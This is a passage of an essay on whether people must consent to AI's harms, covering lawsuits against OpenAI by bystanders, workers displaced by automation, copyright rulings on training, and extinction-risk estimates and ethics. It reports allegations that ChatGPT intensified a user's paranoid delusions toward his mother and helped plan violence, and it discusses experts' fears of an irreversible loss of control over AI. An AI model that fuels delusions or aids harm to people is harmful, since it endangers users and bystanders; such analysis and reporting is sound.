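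OpenAI has already used a user's conduct as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's reply that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product. Whether or not that defence succeeds against a user's family, a bystander has not misused anything. OpenAI can still argue that the user, not ChatGPT, caused the bystander's injury, but that is an argument about causation and doesn't depend on what anyone agreed to.

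An injured outsider therefore sues in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Users and their families can too. The American law firm McGuireWoods (2025) set out the main theories in a legal alert on suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible, that OpenAI failed to warn of known dangers, and that the company did not take reasonable care.

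These theories depend on what a company made and what it could have foreseen, so they can apply to people who never dealt with it. A complaint quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o created a foreseeable risk of "harmful conduct directed at identifiable individuals". In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let people sue a carmaker after a car that somebody else had bought crashed into theirs. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a different one. The court treated the bystanders' lack of choice as a reason to protect them, which would weaken a developer's argument that users' choices count for everyone.

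### Suits for people who were not the user

Several people have sued OpenAI over what someone else did after using ChatGPT. The allegations in their complaints are one side's account of what happened, and a case may end before a judge or jury weighs the evidence and makes a finding.

Police said that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate was suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) identified the plaintiff as First County Bank, her executor. The law authorizes an executor to act for the person who died, but using ChatGPT doesn't give anyone the authority to act for other people.

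Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to halt it in favour of his mother's case in state court. According to Daily Journal (2026), the mother's case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, while the estate's centres on whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. Both cases concern his conversations with ChatGPT, but if he gave up any rights by accepting OpenAI's terms, he gave up only his own.

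The Adams suit has not gone to trial. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had grouped 12 such suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. Neither the grouping nor the federal ruling decides whether ChatGPT played any part in her death.

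In another case, James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. His suit might still succeed, since civil courts require less proof than criminal ones, but he may first have to show that there was a plot.

Courts can sometimes protect an outsider before anyone proves liability. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that the judge kept it blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order was temporary, and the judge did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong. But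 the order still restricted his use of the account to protect someone else, which suggests that his agreement with OpenAI was not the only thing that mattered.

The largest group of suits concerns Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, most of them at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for concerning behaviour but did not tell the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The first families sued in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported thirty more complaints in September from people who had been present, including students, teachers and a principal.

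Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reported 41 suits by 20 November, with the provincial government and the local school district among the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. No court has yet decided who is right. At the next hearing, on 17 December, the judge will consider OpenAI's request to have the case tried in British Columbia and a newspaper publisher's request to open the records.

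OpenAI has also asked the judge to dismiss the suits. In ruling on such a request, a judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling therefore won't show whether the plaintiffs' account is true, and they will still have to prove it if the suits go ahead.

According to Infobae, OpenAI argues that the case should be dismissed because the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and because the company had no duty to warn the police. California law can require a psychotherapist to protect people whom a patient threatens, and the husband of one victim invoked this duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also says that the rules on defective products don't apply because ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a "product".

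These arguments concern what OpenAI owed the victims, and they don't depend on whether Van Rootselaar or a billion other people accepted the terms of use. If the judge agrees that OpenAI owed the victims no legal duty, the victims had no legal claim for anyone to waive. If she disagrees, OpenAI's contract with Van Rootselaar, who shot them, won't give it a defense against their claims.

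## Do workers displaced by automation need to have consented?

Nobody asked the translator in Porto for permission before her agencies switched to machine translation. Her case is harder than the farmer's because she must have had a claim in order to object that she never waived it, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a claim to keep their customers.

### Losing to a competitor

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. He defended competition in chapter 5 even though it harms the losers, acknowledging that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort. He thought that mankind does better if people pursue their aims regardless, so the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared their disappointment. In his view, society should step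 in only when the winners use means that it is against the general interest to allow, such as fraud or force.

By this standard, the translator's agencies did nothing wrong. They bought a cheaper service, just as they might have hired a cheaper translator.

Economists also distinguish losses that reach people through prices from direct harms such as pollution. Suppose a job that used to pay the translator €100 now pays €40. If she still takes it, she loses €60, but her customer keeps that €60. If a chemical plant poisons €60 worth of a fisherman's catch, nobody else gets the fish. Economists therefore usually want governments to tax or restrict the plant, but not to stop prices from falling.

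The comparison shows only that the translator's loss is matched by someone else's gain, not that the customer ought to have the money. The translator may need it much more. But the comparison helps explain why giving her a veto would be as strange as giving one to the old café owner. A single translator's refusal could prevent a hospital in Nairobi from cheaply translating a leaflet for a patient who has never used AI either.

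Mill's argument helps the developers less than it first appears to, because it rests on the general interest and not on any right of the winners. In the same chapter he called trade a social act, which society may in principle regulate, and he defended free trade because he thought it worked better than the alternatives. If rapid automation served mankind badly, someone who agreed with Mill could support restricting it. But the public would make that decision, and no individual worker could veto it.

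### Work that trained the system

If the translation system learned from the translator's own published work, the developer would have used something of hers as well as competing with her. A café owner has no claim to his customers, but he could reasonably object if the new café had photocopied his recipe book before opening.

A developer might reply that training a model on translators' work is like a young translator learning from older ones' books, which nobody needs permission to do. But a young translator doesn't copy millions of books, and she can't take on every job in the city at once.

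American courts have not settled which comparison is better. The fair use doctrine lets people use copyrighted work without permission in limited cases. Judges consider, among other things, whether the use serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes two rulings by California judges in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training of a language model on books was fair use, but he did not excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they offered no meaningful evidence of market harm. He added that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay.

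Anthropic settled the claims about pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, so the payment settled only the dispute over how Anthropic had got the books. The settlement releases the company only from claims about its conduct up to 25 August 2025 and doesn't cover what its models produce, so authors were compensated for past conduct without giving permission for anything in future.

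Another case is closer to the translator's complaint because the owner had refused permission. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts that Thomson Reuters declined to license the material, and that ROSS obtained training material derived from it through a third party. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court held that this was not fair use. ROSS had used Westlaw's summaries of points of law to build a competing product, though it could have trained on the court opinions, which were free.

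The court expressly distinguished ROSS's tool, which returned existing passages and couldn't write new ones, from generative AI. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a chatbot's developer needs permission. Thomson Reuters, which owned the copyright, had refused permission, and the ruling didn't depend on whether the editors who wrote the summaries had agreed to anything. If the translator signed her copyright over to her agencies, the legal right to refuse might likewise belong to the companies that stopped hiring her.

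The judges also disagree about whether a missed licence fee is a harm. According to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the appeals court recognised a potential market for licensing the summaries as training data. Chhabria had called this kind of reasoning circular when the use serves a new purpose. An author loses a licence fee only if the developer had to buy a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide.

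The moral argument could be circular in the same way. The translator can't show that a developer needed her permission by pointing out that it didn't pay for that permission. She needs a separate reason, and a fairly good one is that she made the texts the developer used to build something that does her job. Her complaint is that the developer took her work, and losing her income makes that worse.

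Even so, requiring her permission to train on her work would not protect her from displacement. Her translations are a tiny part of the training data, so the system would have worked about as well without them. A developer that had licensed every text it used could still have displaced her. A colleague who had never published a translation would have had no such claim, though he might have lost just as much work.

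### A few firms and a whole labour market

Automation may be too large a change to compare with opening a café. A café owner who loses his customers to a new competitor can look for work elsewhere. If a few companies automated most office work within several years, people in many occupations would need new jobs at the same time, and the jobs they might have moved to would be disappearing too. A decision to automate on that scale looks more like government policy than like opening a café.

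The comparison with policy isn't exact, because a developer that releases a model doesn't dismiss anyone. Thousands of employers and customers decide whether to use it, and if one developer held back, a rival might not. But it seems right that a change on this scale would call for a public decision. Researchers disagree about whether a change like this has begun.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

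They found no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

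The study does not establish that AI caused this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but the difference shrank to about 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues took account of how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap was also smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says they can't yet answer the causal question definitively.

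Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of the decline. It makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people. Jobs that can be done from home also tend to be most exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one factor may attribute the other's effect to it.

Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, much higher exposure to either (by two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank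 sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. The two studies also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

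Other evidence suggests causes besides AI. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reported that unemployment had risen both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. This is suggestive, though the two groups could be losing work for different reasons. Deming's timing point is a stronger objection, but it can't easily explain why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026.

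AI may well have made it harder for some young people to find their first job, but nobody has shown that it has transformed the whole labour market. For now, the argument about a few firms' power over everyone's work depends mostly on what those firms may do later. Translation could still be an exception, and a study of full-time employees wouldn't detect it if the people losing work were freelancers.

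The payroll study also found that employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, rather than dismissing them more often. So the typical person affected may be a 23-year-old who sends out eighty applications and never learns which of them would have succeeded a few years earlier. She resembles Mill's disappointed competitor even more closely than the translator does. Nobody could have asked for her consent either, because no employer knows which applicants it would have hired if AI didn't exist.

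### Rules the losers could accept

Someone who loses at cards has little to complain about if she chose to play and knew the stakes. Hardly anyone chooses to enter the labour market in that sense, since most people have to earn a living. If it is fair that some people lose out there, that must be partly because the rules leave them in a tolerable position. They can claim unemployment benefit, retrain, or try another trade, and they also gain whenever they buy something that competition has made cheaper.

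Mill's argument is more convincing when these conditions hold. Someone who fails one examination can usually sit another. The translator is worse off if her unemployment insurance doesn't cover freelancers and the available courses prepare her for other jobs that AI may soon do. At the start of her career, she couldn't have bought private insurance against the decline of translation, because insurers don't generally sell it. This also weakens the economists' reassuring comparison with pollution, which works best when people can insure themselves against large losses.

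I think this reply is the best of the three, but it supports a claim to help, not a right to refuse. Workers in a factory without fire exits can demand them, and their employer can't fix the problem by getting the workers to sign a form. Likewise, the translator can demand insurance and retraining from her government, which could tax the companies that profit from automation to pay for them. She also has good reason to want the scheme in place before the jobs go, because a promise to design one afterwards would leave her carrying the risk in the meantime.

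Permission makes an act acceptable before it happens, while compensation makes up for a loss. The two are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. Writers in the Anthropic case received money for copying they had not permitted, and a volunteer in a drug trial may give permission and receive nothing. Robert Nozick argued that compensating people can sometimes make it permissible to act without their permission, but even then they have not consented.

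Separating the question of support from the question of consent helps the translator, because she can ask for support without proving that anyone needed her permission. It also limits what a developer can infer from paying for that support. If OpenAI funded a generous retraining scheme and she enrolled, that would not mean she had accepted OpenAI's plans.

### A say in the firm

In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (2024), the political philosopher Carol Gould argues that workers are entitled to more than help after the fact and should share in running the firm. In her view, a company is a common activity organised around shared goals, whose members are the people who work in it. People need to take part in such activities to develop their abilities, and some members will dominate the others unless all have an equal right to help decide what the group does. Gould doesn't want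 everyone to vote on everything, but she thinks managers should answer to the workers, and ideally the workers should choose them.

Gould would give outsiders a lesser right, based on a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. She limits the principle to people whose ability to fulfil their basic human rights is seriously at stake, since almost everyone is slightly affected by almost everything. These people should be able to put their own case to the decision-makers, because managers who only imagine what outsiders want may get it wrong. Outsiders who stand to be affected more than the decision-makers may be entitled to full participation.

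Gould says that workers need much greater opportunities to address the consequences of automation, both at work and in politics. Her theory would give employees a large say in whether their company replaces them with AI. It would give less of a say to the translator, who as a freelancer is probably not a member of any of the agencies she works for. If her income has fallen far enough to threaten an adequate standard of living, she would have a right to be heard, perhaps through a public regulator, since Gould expects much of the input from outsiders to happen above the level of the firm.

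The 23-year-old applicant raises a more serious problem. Gould acknowledges that worker-run firms might be reluctant to take on new workers as equal members. In the payroll study, employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly complements people's work, especially for experienced staff. Those staff could vote democratically for AI tools and against hiring juniors. A vote inside the firm would then protect people who already have jobs without helping those who have been losing out.

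For people outside any firm, Gould proposes a guaranteed basic income or some other material support. She argues that the unemployed are deeply affected by economic policy but have little influence over it, and that they can't take part in politics properly without the essentials of life. But even an employee with a full vote doesn't consent to the outcome just by having that vote. If she votes against automating her department and loses, she has not agreed to the decision, though it may still be legitimate.

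### What workers can refuse

Hollywood's writers have won more control over AI than most workers have. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiated rules on AI after a 2023 strike and kept them in a new contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030. As WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a company can't require a writer to use software such as ChatGPT, and it must tell her if material it gives her came from AI. A writer may choose to use AI if the company agrees.

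Another rule in the contract may protect jobs better than the right to refuse does. If a company gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to revise, it can't pay her only for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the screenplay's first writer. The company can still use AI to write a first draft, but it saves less money by doing so.

Writers have much less control over whether AI is trained on their scripts. Fortune (2023) reported that the earlier contract did not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own. Under the new memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), a studio must notify the union in writing if it is paid to license scripts to an outside company for training a commercially available AI system. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence and any payment to writers, but it can't block the deal. The clause doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system.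 The WGA still reserves the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids such training.

Still, the writers' agreement is a much better example of collective consent than anything ChatGPT's users have done. The union negotiated for its members and asked them to approve the result. WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reported that 4,282 voted in favour and 456 against. The 456 are bound by terms they rejected, but their union had the authority to bargain for them. Translators in Porto had no vote and aren't bound by the contract, although AI trained on Hollywood scripts might one day compete with those who translate subtitles.

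In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule gives an employee a human decision-maker, which helps if the software has made a mistake about her. It doesn't give her a right to keep her job, since a manager can review her case carefully and still dismiss her because a chatbot now does her work. The rule also covers only firing, so it doesn't help applicants who were never hired.

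All these rules concern what an employer may do with AI. An employee can accept her employer's use of a system without consenting to how a developer built it or to what it builds next. Suppose one of the translator's agencies offers her work checking machine translations at a third of her old rate, and she takes it. She has agreed to do that work for that money, but she hasn't agreed to let the developer train on her books, and nobody has asked her whether it should build a system that needs no checking. Under Lazar's test of whether people had a reasonable alternative, even her agreement with the agency counts for less if she took the job because she had no other way to pay the rent.

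## May people be exposed to catastrophic risk without agreeing to it?

The translator in Porto may have had no claim to keep her customers, but the farmer in Bolivia certainly has a claim that nobody kill him. It is harder to say when he has a claim that nobody endanger him. Any lorry that passes his field could hit him, and the drivers don't ask for his agreement. If AI developers need his agreement and lorry drivers don't, something more than the existence of a risk must explain the difference.

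### Russian roulette

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks the developers' conduct is outrageous. In a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he said the heads of AI companies are "playing Russian roulette with every human being". He compared them to intruders who hold a gun to our children's heads and pull the trigger because they might get incredibly rich, and said, "Did they ask us? No." He also blames governments. He told the news agency AFP that letting private companies do this was "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026).

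Russell objects that the danger is huge and that nobody agreed to it, but either can be true without the other. Someone who fires a revolver with one bullet in a million chambers at a sleeping stranger imposes a tiny risk without consent. Russian roulette also doesn't benefit the person being shot at, whereas AI might one day cure the farmer's children of a disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, which raises the question of what people would agree to if asked.

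NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reported in September 2026 that Russell wants developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. This remedy doesn't require asking everybody for consent. People who live under a flight path never consented to the planes overhead, but most of us think strict safety rules make their consent unnecessary. So lack of consent seems to matter most when a danger is too large, or too poorly understood, for a careful regulator to accept.

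### How large is the danger?

Russell said on the podcast that even the people building AI put the odds of extinction higher than the odds of dying in a round of Russian roulette, which are about 17% with one bullet in six chambers. He cited 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30% from Elon Musk. Those are the top ends of the ranges in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Musk. It also lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun, at under 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.9%.

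A large survey gives a better idea of what AI researchers in general think. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes results that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. The group had asked people who publish at the main AI conferences how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter of respondents said 25% or more.

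These numbers have weaknesses. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and their answers date from December 2024. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less. The question also combined extinction with a loss of power that many people might survive. The results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 50.5% for people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard, against 16.2% for researchers in 2023. The two groups answered slightly different versions of the question, but people who attend an event about AI risk can be expected to worry about it.

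Several researchers gave newer estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of just 103 researchers that October, in which 30.4% found it very plausible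 that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

Forecasters think a smaller disaster is quite likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, said 70%. Such an event could be a very bad industrial accident far from the Andes.

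All these figures are judgments, whereas a surgeon can look up the death rate for an operation and tell her patient. This makes informed consent difficult, as well as prediction. Even an honest developer could tell the farmer only that some experts think AI is very unlikely to kill him and others think it very likely will.

### Eight thousand deaths

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has started to lift. The driver asks whether you and your family want him to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would decline. Häggström was writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, and he thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had even more reason for restraint than the driver. Nobody knew the odds, billions of lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the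 driver, had not asked the people he might be endangering. Häggström accepts that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes.

GPT-5 did not kill everyone, but that doesn't show that releasing it was reasonable. A taxi driver who jumps a canal is reckless even if the taxi lands safely on the other side.

Häggström agrees that nobody can avoid risk altogether. Even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Some probability of extinction must therefore be low enough to ignore, and he considers one in a million as the threshold. With eight billion people alive, that chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which seems a lot for one product.

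To treat that figure like 8,000 actual deaths, we have to assume that a tiny chance of an enormous loss is as bad as the certainty of a proportionally smaller one. Decision theorists have argued about this for decades, and Häggström won't forbid the release because of the multiplication alone. We also have to assume that someone knows the probability. The figure also leaves out benefits. If the same model were certain to save 20,000 lives by speeding up medical research, the farmer might be safer with it.

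The figure also counts only people alive today. Häggström notes that including 10 quadrillion future people, Bostrom's conservative estimate, would raise the expected toll to 10 billion. He thinks this is unnecessary because people alive now already have sufficient grounds for complaint. He seems to be right, since even LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, among the lowest in this debate, amounts to 800,000 of the eight billion people alive.

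The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2% because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio disagrees, and Fortune quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction is "not acceptable". Knowing more about computers won't settle this disagreement. Whatever level of risk Aaronson accepts, he can consent to it only for himself, not for Bengio or the farmer.

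Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, a developer could say the same of GPT-6, and its rivals could say it of their own models. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35).

This assumes that each release carries an independent risk, but the risks of different AI models may be linked. If the danger depends on one fact about how developers build these systems, surviving the first release is good evidence about the next, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But the risk per release may grow if each model is more capable than the last. Aaronson was giving a limit for AI development as a whole, so the calculation doesn't refute him. To keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. Someone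 who accepts a 2% risk once has not agreed to run it 35 times, and a developer who asked her about each model separately would never tell her the total.

### If everyone may refuse

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. They must tell her the risks, and if she refuses, they can't go ahead. Häggström finds it plausible at first that Altman would need the same kind of consent before risking anybody's life, but he sees a difficulty and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Informed consent out of context* (2006).

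Hansson raises a dilemma. If everyone affected by a project may veto it, almost any project that affects many people will fail, because somebody will always object. If they have no veto, they aren't giving informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, a villager who vetoed a railway would stop it for everybody. Häggström thinks such vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made us rich.

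One possible response is to give people a veto only over projects that might kill everyone, which are very few and don't include railways. But some projects meant to prevent a catastrophe also risk causing one. Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to geoengineering* (2016) discusses consent to deliberate, large-scale changes to the climate. Häggström regards this as perhaps the closest comparison in the literature to releasing superhuman AI, because both could affect practically everyone on the planet.

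Suppose several countries want to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They can't cool only the people who agree, and they might change the rainfall on the farmer's land. If he could veto the plan, he would be deciding for islanders who will lose their homes to rising seas and who never agreed to global warming. Somebody will bear a serious risk without having consented to it, whether or not the countries go ahead.

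Aaronson's case for accepting a 2% risk has the same form, since he thinks that holding back AI would leave us exposed to other dangers. This is fair in principle, but scientists can measure how much the planet has warmed, while nobody has shown that we face a comparable threat that only superhuman AI could avert. Until somebody does, refusing to gamble on AI looks much safer than refusing to do anything about the climate.

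Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit engineering projects on this scale. He still argues that it would be unjust for developers to go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent", because AI is likely to upend every part of the labour market and transform society even if it causes no catastrophe. He would want elections in which AI risk dominated the campaigns and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he thought that neither condition was met.

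This is a reasonable demand, but Hansson could point out that a vote isn't informed consent either, because voters on the losing side can't opt out of extinction. If 60% of the world voted for a 10% chance of dying in exchange for a cure for ageing, the other 40% would face the same danger. An election might still be the fairest way to decide, but it wouldn't settle how much danger a majority may impose on people who voted against it.

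### Why nobody asks before driving

A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Cars kill more than a million people a year, so if only expected deaths mattered, driving would be much harder to justify than that chance of extinction. Yet hardly anybody thinks drivers need each pedestrian's consent.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) reports Hansson's view that we may expose a person to a risk if and only if the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, a woman who drives to work endangers her neighbours, and they endanger her when they drive, but she also benefits from the ambulances and fresh vegetables that travel by road. Even a farmer without a car benefits, because somebody has to take his potatoes to market. If every journey needed everyone's consent, they would all be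 worse off.

A drunk driver can't use this defence. The system works to people's advantage partly because it has speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance, and he has broken its rules. His neighbours don't have to accept the risk of his driving drunk just because they put up with ordinary traffic.

It is much less clear that building superhuman AI passes Hansson's test. The farmer can't endanger OpenAI in return, though this may not matter, because the test requires only that he benefit. He might well benefit, for example if an AI system found a treatment for potato blight. But the gain would have to outweigh the danger to him, and nobody can say how large the danger is. It is also unclear who should decide whether he is better off, and the developer would have a conflict of interest.

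People also made driving safer by learning from accidents: engineers studied crashes, and governments required seat belts. Russell said on the podcast that the head of a leading AI company expects something similar and regards a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would finally make governments regulate. Road safety could improve in roughly this way only because each crash left plenty of people alive to learn from it.

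### Paying the victims

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered another way to permit risky acts without everyone's consent. He believed that nobody may violate a person's rights without that person's agreement. If I may not injure you, may I do something that has a small chance of injuring you? Banning all such acts would rule out nearly everything, and Nozick saw no principled way to decide, within a theory of natural rights, which probabilities are too high.

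He therefore explored permitting some risky acts provided that whoever performs them compensates the victims. This is attractive when asking first is impossible. A driver doesn't know whom he might hit, so he can't negotiate with them in advance, but he can buy insurance and pay them afterwards.

Nozick didn't think that compensation could make every act permissible. If people could break anyone's arm as long as they paid the victim, many people who were never attacked would still be afraid to go out, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. He thought this was a reason to prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. His argument helps explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on a whole population that knows about it, but it doesn't cover the farmer, who has never heard of superhuman AI and so isn't afraid of it.

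Extinction is a simpler problem for the proposal. Nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. A developer couldn't insure against extinction, because the insurer would be dead too. A rule that requires payment after the harm therefore costs a developer nothing in the one case where the harm is greatest.

A developer might offer to pay people beforehand for bearing the risk. Suppose we value a life at $1 million. Compensating everyone for a one-in-a-million chance of death would then cost $1 per person, or $8 billion in total, which a large technology company could afford. A 1% chance would cost $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion, which is most of what the world produces in a year. And many people wouldn't accept a 1% chance of death for $10,000. So a developer could afford to compensate everyone only for risks so small that hardly anyone would complain about them.

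Nozick also held that we may owe compensation to people whom we stop from taking risks. If we forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, we make ourselves safer at his expense, so we ought to compensate him for the disadvantage. But Nozick limited this principle to activities that most people do and that are important in their lives, and he meant to exclude people who play Russian roulette on unwilling victims. If Russell's comparison is fair, then on Nozick's view a government that stopped the developers would not owe them compensation.

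### Principles that nobody could reject

Contractualists ask whether each person could accept the rules under which others endanger her. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on her own behalf, and we compare the objections one by one instead of adding them up. The farmer therefore can't object that eight thousand people are expected to die, only that he has a one-in-a-million chance of dying himself, which is roughly the risk of travelling a few hundred kilometres by car.

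Contractualists disagree about when to assess these objections. Some, including Johann Frick, look at people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If a vaccine protects a million children from a deadly disease but will kill one of them, and nobody knows which, each child still has much better prospects with the vaccine than without it, so no child has a reasonable objection. Applied to AI, this approach would probably permit a one-in-a-million risk that came with real benefits for the farmer, but it wouldn't permit a 10% risk unless he would otherwise face something almost as bad.

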